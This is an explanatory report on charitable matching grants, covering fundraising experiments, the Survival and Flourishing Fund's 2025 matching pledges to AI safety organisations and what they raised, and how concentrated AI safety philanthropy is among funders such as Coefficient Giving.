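Announcing the gift raised the average donation from €74 to €132, though it didn't attract more donors. Turning the gift into a 1x match then raised the amount the opera received per donor by 40%, from €132 to €185, but reduced the average donation by 30%, from €132 to €92. With the match, donors could give €40 less and still provide the workshops with more money than before. This crowding out was only partial, because the match more than made up for the smaller donations.

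The average gift fell proportionally more than total giving did, because slightly more people gave when there was a match. For every thousand letters sent, donors gave about €4,600 when the opera announced the gift and €3,800 when it offered the 1x match. *Comparing Charitable Fundraising Schemes* (Huck, Rasul and Shephard, 2013) studied the full mailing of 25,000 letters, and Epperson and Reif report that the announced gift's advantage in total giving was not statistically significant. In a later experiment with opera-goers, also covered by the review, the average gift was 24% smaller with a 1x match than with an announced gift, but enough extra people gave that the total was about 2% higher. On this evidence, a charity that is free to choose would lose little by announcing the gift instead of offering a match, and might raise more.

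### Money received and money newly given

We can use the Munich results to work out how much of a successful match is new money. Suppose a charity sends 10,000 letters, people respond as they did in Munich, and a funder has €60,000 to spend.

| What the funder does | Funder pays | Others give | Charity receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives nothing | €0 | €27,900 | €27,900 |
| Gives €60,000 quietly | €60,000 | €27,900 | €87,900 |
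| Gives €60,000 and lets the charity announce it | €60,000 | €46,200 | €106,200 |
| Offers a 1x match up to €60,000 | €38,500 | €38,500 | €77,000 |

With the match, the charity can truthfully report raising €77,000. The funder gave half of this, and other donors would have given €27,900 anyway. The match persuaded them to give another €10,600, or about 28 cents for each euro the funder paid.

The charity may still be better or worse off, depending on what the funder would have done otherwise. The charity gains €49,100 if the funder would have given nothing, but loses €10,900 if the funder would have given the whole €60,000 without announcing it, because donors leave €21,500 of the pledge unclaimed. The funder could give the charity the unclaimed money anyway, but that would make it the kind of illusory match that GiveWell objected to.

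By the same logic, Huck and Rasul advise a charity that can use a lead gift as it likes to announce the gift. If the funder insists on a match, they say the charity should accept and ask for 1x rather than 0.5x.

The option that raises the most money isn't the one that makes the charity least dependent on the funder. In this example, the funder supplies 68% of the total with a quiet gift, 56% with an announced gift and 50% with a match. A charity that cared enough about independence might reasonably choose the match and accept €29,200 less than it would get from the announced gift. (These figures rest on the gifts of about 430 people, so they are rough.)

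### After the match, and matches with a participation target

A match could also lead people to give earlier instead of giving more, or change how they feel about giving later. *Do Subsidies Increase Charitable Giving in the Long Run?* (Meier, 2007) studied this at the University of Zurich, where students decide each semester whether to give 7 francs to a loan fund and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. Meier had the university offer 600 randomly chosen students a match of 3 or 6 francs if they gave to both funds. Over the next three semesters, Meier compared the 532 who stayed enrolled with 10,847 other students.

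More students gave while the match lasted, but participation in the matched group later fell by enough to make the overall effect negative. If students had simply given earlier than planned, the later fall should have only cancelled the rise. Meier suggests that a financial incentive may make giving less enjoyable, or that students may take a match as a sign that few others are giving. The matched students had given slightly less than the others before the experiment, which could make the later fall look larger than it was.

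Another experiment found almost the reverse. *Small matches and charitable giving* (Karlan, List and Shafir, 2011) tested matches equal to the full donation or a third of it on nearly 20,000 past donors to a charity. Across the whole group, giving rose only after the match deadline had passed. Because the results differ so much, it's hard to say how offering donors a match every year would affect an organisation.

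Some matches depend on how many people take part as well as how much they give. *Contingent match incentives increase donations* (Anik, Norton and Ariely, 2014) reports an experiment with a charitable giving website that asked its donors to switch to monthly giving and offered to match their gifts if 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of that day's donors switched. The 75% target worked best, and *The Power of Matching Donations* (Ariely, 2014) puts the increase at up to 40%. A follow-up online experiment pointed to social proof as a partial explanation, since a 75% target suggests that most people will join in.

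This could interest organisations that want a broad base of regular supporters, since one rich donor can't meet a participation target alone. But the experiment measured commitments to monthly giving, which people can cancel.

### What the experiments show when pooled

*Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Dey and colleagues, 2025, revised July 2026) is a meta-analysis of 137 estimates from 26 papers on matches and on rebates, which refund part of a donor's gift. It measures how strongly people respond to the price of giving, which is what a donor pays for the charity to receive one dollar. A 1x match cuts that price from a dollar to 50 cents. The elasticity is the percentage change in giving divided by the percentage change in price, so a more negative number means a stronger response.

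Clochard and colleagues estimate an elasticity of −2.44 for the total a charity receives under a match, but that total includes the funder's money. If a 1x match didn't change anyone's gift, receipts would still double while the donor's price per dollar received halved, which gives an elasticity of −2. Most of the estimated response could therefore come from the funder's money rather than from donors giving more.

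The elasticity of donors' own gifts is a better measure of how much new money a match brings in. The estimate is −0.50 for matches and rebates combined, which didn't differ significantly on this measure. It shrinks to −0.29 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results. These estimates imply that a 1x match leads donors to give about 25% or 14% more of their own money, respectively. The lower figure is close to the 15% that Karlan and List found for their 1x letter.

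Results vary widely around the average. Clochard and colleagues calculated that in a new study of a 1x match, the change in donors' own gifts would probably fall between a drop of about a third and a rise of more than 80%. Only 11 of the 28 studies in these papers were field experiments in which people didn't know they were taking part. In 15 of the 28, participants gave away money the researchers had just handed them, which is probably easier to part with than their own.

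Epperson and Reif reached a similar view without pooling the studies' results. A match usually raised donors' own gifts or left them about the same compared with an ordinary letter, so it was unlikely to backfire in the short term. The evidence was mixed on whether a match did better than an announced lead gift.

### From small donors to large ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people giving small amounts, often to charities they already knew. In Karlan and List's study, past donors' largest previous gifts averaged $59. In Munich the average gift was €99, and the Zurich students were asked for about 12 francs. By comparison, the average donor to MIRI's 2025 fundraiser gave about $5,000, and a foundation might give an AI organisation a hundred times that.

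Richer donors may care less about a match. Steffen Huck's summary of this research, *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, describes an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan in which matching raised total giving by 37%. Huck's explanation is that poorer donors are much more sensitive to price. Karlan and List also found that the match did more to persuade people whose past gifts had been under $35. In Munich, though, opera-goers who bought expensive tickets responded to the match much as everyone else did. A foundation also differs from even the richest of them because it can investigate a group itself and ask the lead funder what will happen to unclaimed money.

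AI organisations often want a match to attract people who have never supported them. The 2011 study by Karlan and colleagues is discouraging because the match tended to encourage active supporters but either had no effect on lapsed ones or put them off. People who have never given may respond differently from both groups. Professional judgement may not answer this question either. Goswami and Urminsky asked experienced fund managers to predict how new kinds of match would perform, tested the predictions on donors in two field studies, and concluded that experiments seem indispensable.

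These studies also count only gifts to the charity running the experiment, so they miss any money that a match draws away from similar groups. This omission matters more for organisations that share a few dozen large donors than for a civil liberties group with 50,000 past donors. Epperson and Reif list competition between fundraisers among the subjects that most need more research.

None of the experiments measured whether a match made the recipient more independent. The closest measure is the number of donors, which the match in Karlan and List's mailing raised by about four per thousand letters. That doesn't show whether four more people giving $44 each would make a director more willing to oppose a major funder. To find out, researchers would have to follow organisations for years and see whether those that gained donors through matching became more willing to criticise the lead funder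 or turn down its money.

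## Matching grants at AI organisations

The evidence on matching at AI organisations comes from grant lists and fundraising pages rather than experiments. MIRI has the longest history of matching. Supporters such as Guy Srinivasan were matching other people's gifts in the early 2010s, and MIRI ran more matching challenges later in the decade. The sums were small by present standards. According to Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, its most successful fundraiser of any kind up to 2015 raised $631,957 from 263 donors.

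A much larger matching programme, announced in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, began in 2025 and covers many organisations at once.

### Who received matches in 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round, including $8.83 million in matching pledges to 29 organisations, about a third of those on its list. Another $0.88 million, which the fund had already awarded as Speculation Grants, carried the same matching condition. Together, the two amounts made 28% of the round dependent on gifts from other donors.

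MIRI, PIBBSS and Palisade Research held $3.31 million of the $8.83 million, or about 38%. PIBBSS brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, and Palisade Research tests whether AI systems will do things like resist being shut down. The eight largest pledges, shown below, made up 70% of the money. The last column is calculated from each organisation's matching rate.

| Organisation | Total recommended | Matching pledge | Share of total | Outside money needed to claim it all |
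|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 | 87% | $1,392,000 |
| PIBBSS | $1,014,000 | $994,000 | 98% | $994,000 |
| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | $928,000 | 82% | $928,000 |
| FAR.AI | $919,000 | $719,000 | 78% | $2,876,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $756,000 | $696,000 | 92% | $2,784,000 |
| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 | $500,000 | 25% | $500,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,311,000 | $500,000 | 38% | $2,000,000 |
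| METR | $548,000 | $428,000 | 78% | $428,000 |

The table slightly understates the matching funds some of them could offer donors. Palisade advertised a match of up to $1,133,000, the entire amount recommended for it, and MIRI also counted its full $1,607,000 as matching money in its final accounts. In both cases, the table's figure is lower by the amount of the organisation's earlier Speculation Grant.

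Some organisations received large grants with little or no matching. The AI Policy Institute got $1,635,000 and SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, got $1.5 million, both entirely as ordinary grants. RAND's technology and security centre got $1,022,000, including a $22,000 match. The matching share depends on the baseline and target that each applicant chose, so a high share should not be read as a sign of distrust. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI, got a $500,000 pledge and received three-quarters of its money without conditions.

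To claim every pledge in full, the 29 organisations would have had to raise about $15.4 million from others. Four of them would have had to raise $9.1 million of that, because they had chosen a rate of 0.25x. So if every match had succeeded, the total would have looked impressive largely because of a few organisations that already expected to raise millions.

A few evaluators strongly influenced the largest pledges. One of the round's three panels, the Freedom Track, focused on preventing concentrations of authority. Its three evaluators recommended 97% of MIRI's money and 99% of PIBBSS's. MIRI's chief executive and president were also evaluators, but they sat on the Main Track, which supplied only $46,000 of MIRI's total.

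### What the pledges brought in

The last deadline passed on 30 September 2026. Donors' receipts should show the fund how much each organisation claimed, but there is no public list. The available information is partial and comes from the recipients.

MIRI has published the fullest account. It claimed its whole match and gained 195 new donors, who gave about $685,000. Including the match, MIRI raised $3.4 million, a record for the organisation but 57% of its $6 million target. It expected to spend much of 2026 trying to raise the rest.

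In January, an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to meet the target, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. Both gifts came after the matching deadline. Counting them, MIRI raised about $16.3 million, of which Tallinn, Moskovitz and the anonymous donor supplied nearly 90% and the fundraiser's 350 or so donors about 11%. The match widened MIRI's base of supporters, or at least coincided with a wider one, but the two later gifts did far more for its finances.

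The results for other organisations are patchier:

- **AI Safety Camp** had $50,000 of its $110,000 pledge left when AI Safety Camp appealed for donations before a deadline of 31 March 2026. That suggests other gifts had already accounted for about $60,000. It has published no final total.
- **Lightcone Infrastructure** recorded $1,457,155 on its donation page, against a goal of $2 million. How much of the match it claimed is not public.
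- **Palisade Research** had recorded only $52,667 on its online campaign page by May 2026, after its deadline. Gifts by other routes may have been much larger, but it has published no overall total.
- **ALTER**, an Israeli nonprofit with a $22,000 pledge, was still looking for matching donations at the end of 2025.

PIBBSS, the Centre for the Governance of AI and METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, had pledges totalling $2.1 million. No outcome appears to be public for any of them.

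AI Safety Camp's appeal shows how hard it is to get an independent second opinion in a small field. It opened with praise from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who called the camp the "gold standard" of its type. Mowshowitz was also one of the three evaluators on the Freedom Track, which had recommended all of the camp's $200,000. One aim of the matching programme is to defer to other donors, but donors persuaded by his endorsement would partly have been deferring to the evaluators.

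Lightcone runs the discussion site LessWrong and a conference campus in Berkeley. The fund's list shows a $500,000 pledge to Lightcone at 0.25x, but Lightcone advertised a 12.5% match on up to $2.6 million, worth at most $325,000. If every gift recorded in Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) qualified for the match, it would be about $182,000 on the advertised terms and $364,000 at 0.25x. Either way, the match was probably a minor part of the appeal, because Lightcone had also told readers that it expected to shut down if it couldn't raise about $1.4 million, which is a much stronger reason to give than a 12.5% match.

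Palisade was also under pressure. In December 2025 it had enough money for about seven months, and hoped that filling the match would keep it going through 2026 and pay for several new staff (Palisade Research, 2025). The gifts shown on its fundraising page, *Help us research catastrophic AI risks and tell the world*, would claim less than 5% of the advertised match, but this doesn't show that the match failed, since a foundation could have filled it by bank transfer. ALTER had less at stake because, as ALTER Israel (2025) told supporters, its basic work was already funded through most of 2026 without the match.

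At the other extreme, some pledges were very small compared with the recipient's other income. FAR.AI, a research institute, needed $2.9 million in outside gifts to claim its $719,000 pledge. It raised more than $30 million from several funders, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, and planned to double its research team from 15 people to more than 30. If a tenth of that money came from eligible funders and arrived within the matching period, FAR.AI could claim the whole pledge. Funders are very unlikely to have committed sums this large because of a 25% match.

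Timaeus, a research group, is a similar case. It had a $206,000 pledge at 0.75x, so it needed about $275,000 from others to receive the full amount. Coefficient Giving made it two grants in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million, according to *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026). Either grant would have filled the match several times over if it arrived during the matching period, but the match wouldn't then have brought Timaeus any new supporters. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new organisation with $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

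### The 2026 round and an alternative to matching

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million. About half is for the main track, and the rest is for the Freedom Track, a Fairness Track and separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. The fund planned to announce the main results in September and the others by the end of November, but none appear to be public as of early December. Once published, the results may show whether the organisations that had matches in 2025 asked for them again.

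Lightcone, which had helped develop the software behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds, has built a platform that lets large funders share costs without matching. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* explains that two funders who want to support the same project on the platform split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. If one is giving $3 million and the other $1 million, and both want to make the same $400,000 grant, the larger funder pays $300,000 and the smaller pays $100,000.

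Every funder would like to go last, because if somebody else pays for a good project first, the others can keep their money for things that only they care about. Proportional splitting addresses this problem. Unlike a match, it has no lead funder, and members can see applications and simulate where their money would go before they commit any. Lightcone charges 5% of grants, including 2% for the evaluators.

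The platform's first round of grants has been decided. The platform may reduce waiting and bargaining among funders who would have given anyway, but it offers no extra money for bringing in a new donor. Because several funders can delegate their decisions to the same evaluators, a grant from five funders might still depend on one person's judgement.

### Universities and government programmes

University fundraisers often use the term "matching" more loosely. Joe and Rika Mansueto gave the University of Chicago $50 million for AI research, the first contribution to a campaign to raise nearly $200 million. The university plans to hire 20 academics in fields ranging from the arts to computer science. The Chicago Maroon reported that the university's president told staff and students the campaign should "inspire matching support from additional donors". EdScoop's *UChicago gets $50M gift to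 run AI challenge* quotes the university calling it a "match challenge".

But neither outlet reported a matching rate, or any condition under which the Mansuetos would withhold their money. On the announced terms, this is a lead gift, like the one in the Munich opera experiment, rather than a matching grant. If the campaign succeeds, other donors will have given three dollars for every dollar from the Mansuetos, but that ratio would be weak evidence of what the gift caused. Less than two weeks earlier, the chair of the university's board had given another $50 million to modernise a campus building, so Chicago can evidently attract gifts of this size without a match.

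The University of Cincinnati's AI ethics centre had federal humanities funding and sought further matching funds. This was a true match if the government held back money until the centre raised gifts, as the NEH does with its challenge grants. It was closer to Chicago's lead gift if the centre already had the federal money and used it to persuade others to give.

Joint programmes between government and private funders are usually shared funding rather than matching grants. For example, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme that paid for university research on the safety of AI systems that learn from data, and funded it together with Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. The funders may have negotiated how much each would pay, and one might not have taken part without the other, but researchers applied in the ordinary way and didn't have to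 raise money from other donors to receive a grant.

Another example, which has drawn criticism, is Moonshots, a programme at the Laude Institute. *Oh Laude-y!* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how the NSF is putting $17.25 million into the programme alongside money from the technology industry. Andy Konwinski, a venture capitalist who co-founded the AI search company Perplexity, started the institute. A committee picks eight teams to receive $250,000 each, and after six months they compete for $10 million in longer-term funding. The programme's conditions concern the research proposals, not outside gifts.

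Bak-Coleman, a vocal opponent of the government's wider science reforms, argues that the permitted topics lean towards what industry prefers, such as retraining workers. Shared funding can raise this worry more than matching does, because a private institute that runs the competition has a committee that helps decide which questions public money will fund, while outside donors in a match affect how much an approved organisation gets.

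### What fundraising totals can show

According to the published totals, MIRI met the condition on its match and gained 195 new donors. It is much harder to tell whether the match was the reason, because 2025 was an unusual year for MIRI. Its leaders had published a bestselling book about the dangers of AI. It had also spent about three years moving from technical research to public advocacy, and it hadn't asked for donations in this way since 2019, so some supporters may have been waiting to be asked. On the other hand, cryptocurrency prices were down, and MIRI's donors have tended to give more when those prices are up.

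MIRI's donations nearly tripled between its 2015 and 2025 fundraisers, not counting the match, but public interest in AI and the wealth of people who work on it also grew enormously over that decade. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the match increased giving.

The best evidence that MIRI's match had an effect is the timing of the donations. About 71% arrived in the last week of December, and MIRI believes that many donors rallied to secure the full match. But the match expired on the last day of the US tax year, when charities receive a rush of gifts anyway. Other organisations had deadlines at the end of March, June or September. A similar rush just before those deadlines would be better evidence that the match changed when people gave, though not that it changed how much they gave.

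In the pooled field and laboratory studies, people gave about 14% to 25% more of their own money under a 1x match. If MIRI's donors responded similarly, they gave roughly $220,000 to $360,000 of the $1.8 million because of the match, and MIRI would have received the remaining $1.4 million or more anyway. The true figure could easily be outside this range, since MIRI's donors gave far larger sums than most people in those studies.

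Early donors face the same problem when they claim credit for an organisation's later success. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *When you donate can matter more than where* credits Timaeus with $32 million, a fifth of the $160 million that Resolution later received, and calculates a 53-fold return on the early money. This is a striking illustration of how much a young organisation can grow, but treating the return as the effect of the early grants assumes that without them Timaeus's researchers would have done nothing that Coefficient Giving wanted to fund.

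Matching might also lead the lead funder to give more, but the fund's totals are not clear evidence that it did. The fund distributed $34.92 million in 2025, its first year of matching, far above its estimate of $10 million to $20 million. However, its rounds had regularly exceeded their estimates before matching began. The main 2024 round, for example, distributed $19.86 million after an estimate of $5 million to $15 million. The 2025 total was also higher than that of the main 2024 round but lower than the roughly $42 million distributed across two rounds in 2023.

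Comparing recipients with and without matches wouldn't solve the problem, because applicants choose whether to ask for one, and those who do are likely to have a donor list or a large grant on the way. A fairer test would take applicants who had all asked for a match and choose at random which of them got one. The others could receive the same amount as an ordinary grant that they were free to announce. With about 29 organisations a year, one gift the size of Moskovitz's could distort the result, so the fund would need to run the test over several rounds and count donors as well as dollars. A cheaper first step would be to use the receipts it already collects to publish how much of each pledge was claimed, how many donors gave, and how many of them were new. Other funders would learn more from those figures than they can now.

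## What grant records show about who pays

Coefficient Giving directs most of the philanthropic money in AI safety. In 2025 it handled about 70% of the giving that can be traced in public records, though the exact share depends on whose list you use and what counts as AI safety. It expects to commit more than $1 billion to the field in 2026. Totals for responsible AI are harder to interpret, because foundations describe groups that scrutinise AI and groups that use it for good causes in much the same language.

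### Coefficient Giving's AI spending

According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which includes training courses and support for new organisations. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

Technical research grew faster than the total. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $46 million for technical research in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. If these sums are part of the totals above, technical research rose from 27% of Coefficient's AI giving to 45%. Neither document breaks down the rest. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that the technical team had spent roughly $25 million on better tests of what AI agents can do. That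 would be more than half of the team's 2024 budget.

Coefficient increased its technical grants after deciding that it had been too slow. Its staff had come to think that more capable models made safety experiments more useful, and that the research was now limited more by money and people than by ideas. Technical grants rose by $111 million in a year. All the other funders in the table below gave a total of about $164 million to all types of AI safety work in 2025.

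Coefficient's plans can also change within months. In March 2026 Berger warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time starting new organisations instead. By September it expected the total to nearly triple.

Coefficient Giving acknowledged in October 2025 that it and Good Ventures made up "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and said other funders could correct its blind spots. It gave the example of technical research, where the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, had been funding some of the work before Coefficient caught up.

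These totals leave out most of what responsible AI groups do. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, describes three kinds of grant, all aimed at worst-case risks. The first helps people see what AI systems can do, through tests for dangerous abilities or journalism about the technology's progress. The second pays for technical and policy safeguards, and the third for training and institutions. Berger and Oehlsen are usually sceptical of regulation that would do little about worst-case risks. A group that investigates biased hiring software would probably need other funders.

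### The other safety funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, gives figures for most of the other large funders. Manifund runs a platform where people publicly post funding proposals. Many of the bulletin's figures are estimates based on sources such as job adverts and staff posts. The table adds the Future of Life Institute, which Manifund covers separately, and combines the four smallest funders.

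| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | 71% | $1,000m | 54% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | 10% | $200m | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | 6% | $64m | 3% |
| Macroscopic | $30m | 5% | $100m | 5% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | 3% | $40m | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | 2% | $20m | 1% |
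| Future of Life Institute | $7m | 1% | no figure | |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250m | 13% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | | $100m | 5% |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0% | $45m | 2% |
| Four smaller funders | $7m | 1% | $33m | 2% |
| **Total** | **$573m** | | **$1,852m** | |

Manifund's total of $409 million for Coefficient is higher than the $351 million Coefficient reported. Manifund added up two Coefficient funds, one for AI ($324 million) and one for opportunities across all global catastrophic risks ($85 million). The second probably includes some work that isn't about AI. Using Coefficient's own figure lowers its share from 71% to 68%.

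The smaller totals are less certain. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds, has given several figures for how much it directed in 2025. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for one of those funds, says over $50 million. A staff member later said over $60 million, and a job advert gave $75 million across all its causes. The Tactical Opportunities Fund has about one full-time employee and publishes no yearly accounts, so its $15 million total is a guess. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, says it will give up to $100 million in 2026, but that includes animal welfare and other causes.

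Even a published total may cover more than one cause. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money went to AI. Schmidt Sciences gave $10 million in safety grants to 27 research projects, but its broader AI portfolio also funds work to advance the technology.

The funders are also not all independent of one another. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 recommendations, published on 30 September, totaled $63 million. Dustin Moskovitz had joined Jaan Tallinn as a second funder and covered $29 million of that. Both also put money into Lightcone Commons. The Astralis Foundation is more independent because it pools money from more than a dozen donors and refuses gifts from major AI companies and their employees.

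The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* found it striking that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been in the field for a long time. Public interest in AI had grown enormously but had not yet produced many large new donors to AI safety.

### The comparison with climate philanthropy

Coefficient has argued that AI safety needs more money by comparing its funding with that for climate change. It estimated that philanthropic funding for climate was $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. That ratio implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety.

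This range is hard to reconcile with Coefficient's other figures. Coefficient's $168 million would have been 22% to 37% of the field's funding in 2024, well below its share in 2025.

The funders with at least a rough figure for 2024 gave a much smaller total of about $250 million, two-thirds of it from Coefficient, which gave $168 million. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $41 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave no more than about $6 million. Longview must have given less than $30 million, because its 2025 total was more than double its 2024 total. The Tactical Opportunities Fund had given perhaps $7 million by the end of the year.

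Part of the difference is money that these lists leave out. General foundations sometimes support AI safety without counting as safety funders. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $450,000 over 2025 and 2026 for international meetings of scientists on AI risk. AI companies also give, and Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million from AI developers and philanthropic partners. Coefficient may also have used a broader definition for the comparison, since its $168 million might exclude some policy grants and money it advised for other donors.

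Even so, the total would be $200 million short of the bottom of Coefficient's range. Coefficient didn't publish its calculation, so the lower total seems a safer guess for 2024. It would also strengthen Coefficient's argument, because climate would then have received 36 to 60 times as much as AI safety. But the ratio has changed quickly. If climate giving has stayed at its 2023 level, it would be only five to eight times the $1.85 billion that Manifund's figures imply for AI safety in 2026. None of these ratios measures how much money either field could use well.

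An older estimate shows how much the definition matters. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, written in 2023, counts only research on reducing risks from highly advanced AI and leaves out fairness, privacy and effects on jobs. Its 2022 figures for the four main funds total about $117 million: $73 million from Coefficient, $32 million from the FTX Future Fund, $7 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $5 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. For 2023 it adds about $45 million from other sources, but $32 million of that is safety research inside AI companies, which counts as spending on AI safety but not as philanthropy.

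### Scrutiny of AI and AI for good causes

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation publishes an unusually detailed list of grants for what it calls AI for public purpose. Its *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024) reports $73.5 million for 2024, shared among 144 organisations. Its *As the World Races to Accelerate AI* reports $75.8 million in 149 grants for 2025. If all of that counted as AI safety, the foundation would have been the second-largest funder in the table above.

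Most of the money helps people use AI or learn about it. In 2025 Open Climate Fix got $900,000 to forecast renewable energy for India's electricity grids, and Jacaranda Health got $600,000 to expand AI tools for maternal health in Africa. Several newsrooms got money to search documents with AI.

Other grants pay for scrutiny of automated systems. Amnesty International received $750,000 for its work on automated government and a new advocacy strategy on AI. The American Civil Liberties Union's foundation received $500,000 for policy analysis and for testing whether online systems discriminate. Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League received $250,000 in 2024.

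The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's categories don't separate these two kinds of work. Its database lists much of the governance work under "Emergent AI", which covers at least 22 grants from 2025, worth about $9 million. One of those grants is for a tool that helps young people with disabilities complete tasks online. The Civil Liberties Union's discrimination testing is listed under "Data as a Public Good".

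Some grants are hard to classify even individually. Recidiviz got $850,000 to help rehabilitation by introducing "ethical AI tooling" in state corrections systems. A supporter could call this responsible AI, while a civil rights group might think AI in prisons needs investigating. A few grants have no obvious connection to AI. The 2024 list includes $250,000 to Oxfam for emergency relief in Gaza and the West Bank, and $45,000 for films about the foundation and its grantees.

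Humanity AI's $500 million commitment raises a similar problem, since its purposes are also broad. Adding the commitment to the separate totals of Humanity AI's members may also count some money twice.

It is therefore easy to exaggerate how much money goes to scrutinizing AI. If all $9 million of the McGovern grants labelled "Emergent AI" funded scrutiny, they would make up 12% of the foundation's 2025 total. The true share could be higher, because some grants for scrutiny have other labels, but finding out would require reading and classifying every grant.

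### Two measures of concentration

Economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, and it can be applied to funders too. The index is the sum of the squares of each funder's percentage share. A field with one funder scores 10,000, and a field with ten equal funders scores 1,000.

Take an invented field whose five funders provide 60%, 15%, 10%, 10% and 5% of the money:

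60² + 15² + 10² + 10² + 5² = 3,600 + 225 + 100 + 100 + 25 = 4,050

Now split the largest funder into two, each with 30%:

30² + 30² + 15² + 10² + 10² + 5² = 900 + 900 + 225 + 100 + 100 + 25 = 2,250

The largest funder accounts for 3,600 of the original 4,050 points, so the split almost halves the index. The index squares each funder's share to give large funders more weight, because one funder with 60% of the money matters more than six with 10% each.

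Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of funders giving equal amounts that would produce the same score. For the invented field, that number is about 2.5 before the split and 4.4 after it. Here are the same calculations for AI safety, using the 2023 overview for 2022 and Manifund's figures for the later years.

| Funders counted | Index | Equivalent number of equal funders |
|---|---|---|
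| 2022, four main funds | 4,700 | 2.1 |
| 2022, without the FTX Future Fund | 7,500 | 1.3 |
| 2025 | 5,300 | 1.9 |
| 2026, expected | 3,300 | 3.0 |
| 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation | 4,200 | 2.4 |

On these figures, AI safety funding was more concentrated in 2025 than funding in the invented field. Coefficient's giving is growing very quickly, but other funders expect theirs to grow faster, so concentration should fall in 2026. Nearly half of that fall depends on the OpenAI Foundation. Manifund's $250 million figure for the foundation is an estimate, and by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of its grants for AI resilience, the programme that includes model safety. The fall also looks slightly larger than it is because the 2025 figure for Astralis is missing.

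The index can also mislead because it measures how evenly funders share the cost in a given year, not whether they will still be giving the next year. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund made AI safety look much less dependent on Coefficient, but the fund then collapsed.

The index also depends on who counts as a separate funder. In the invented example, the split matters only if the two new funders decide independently. If a couple divided their foundation in half and kept the same adviser, the index would fall to 2,250, but applicants would still have to persuade the same people. Combining one donor's gifts through several channels can raise the index. For example, counting Moskovitz's $29 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round as part of Coefficient's share would raise the expected 2026 index from 3,300 to about 3,500.

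Within Coefficient, too, donors can supply money without deciding where it goes. In 2024 about 15% of the money Coefficient raised or directed across all causes came from donors other than Good Ventures. In 2025 these donors supplied over $200 million of a total of more than $1 billion. Coefficient is therefore becoming less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but applicants may not have many more places to apply if more donors follow Coefficient's advice.

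The index describes a whole field, so it can't show how much any one organisation depends on a funder. A better measure of that is the share of the organisation's budget that comes from its largest funder. Suppose five funders each provide a fifth of a field's money, and each funds the whole of one organisation. The index would be only 2,000, but every organisation would lose its entire budget if its funder withdrew.

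Public accounts allow a few rough calculations for real organisations:

- **BlueDot Impact**, which trains people in AI safety and has begun making grants, had raised $71 million in all by September 2026. One three-year grant from Coefficient supplied $25.6 million, or 36%. Coefficient's full share is probably higher, because it also paid BlueDot to take over a programme of career grants.
- **The Long-Term Future Fund** got about 40% of its money from Coefficient in 2022, and about half from direct donations.
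- **MIRI** owed 61% of what it raised in its 2025 fundraiser and just afterwards to Moskovitz.
- **The Survival and Flourishing Fund** relied on Tallinn for its whole 2025 round. In the main 2026 round Tallinn's share fell to 54%, but the rest came from Moskovitz, already the largest donor in the field.

These percentages aren't comparable, since BlueDot's covers its whole history and MIRI's covers a few months. They are more useful for showing how someone can depend on a funder through an intermediary. A researcher with a career grant from BlueDot may be living on money from Coefficient, although Coefficient didn't choose that researcher.

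For many organisations, the size of the grant is public but the budget is not yet. Coefficient staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, or about $23 million a year. That would be about 90% of a $25 million budget, or 45% of a $50 million one. US charities file their tax returns after the year has ended, so we can't use their accounts to calculate the share for 2026 until 2027.

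### What the records miss

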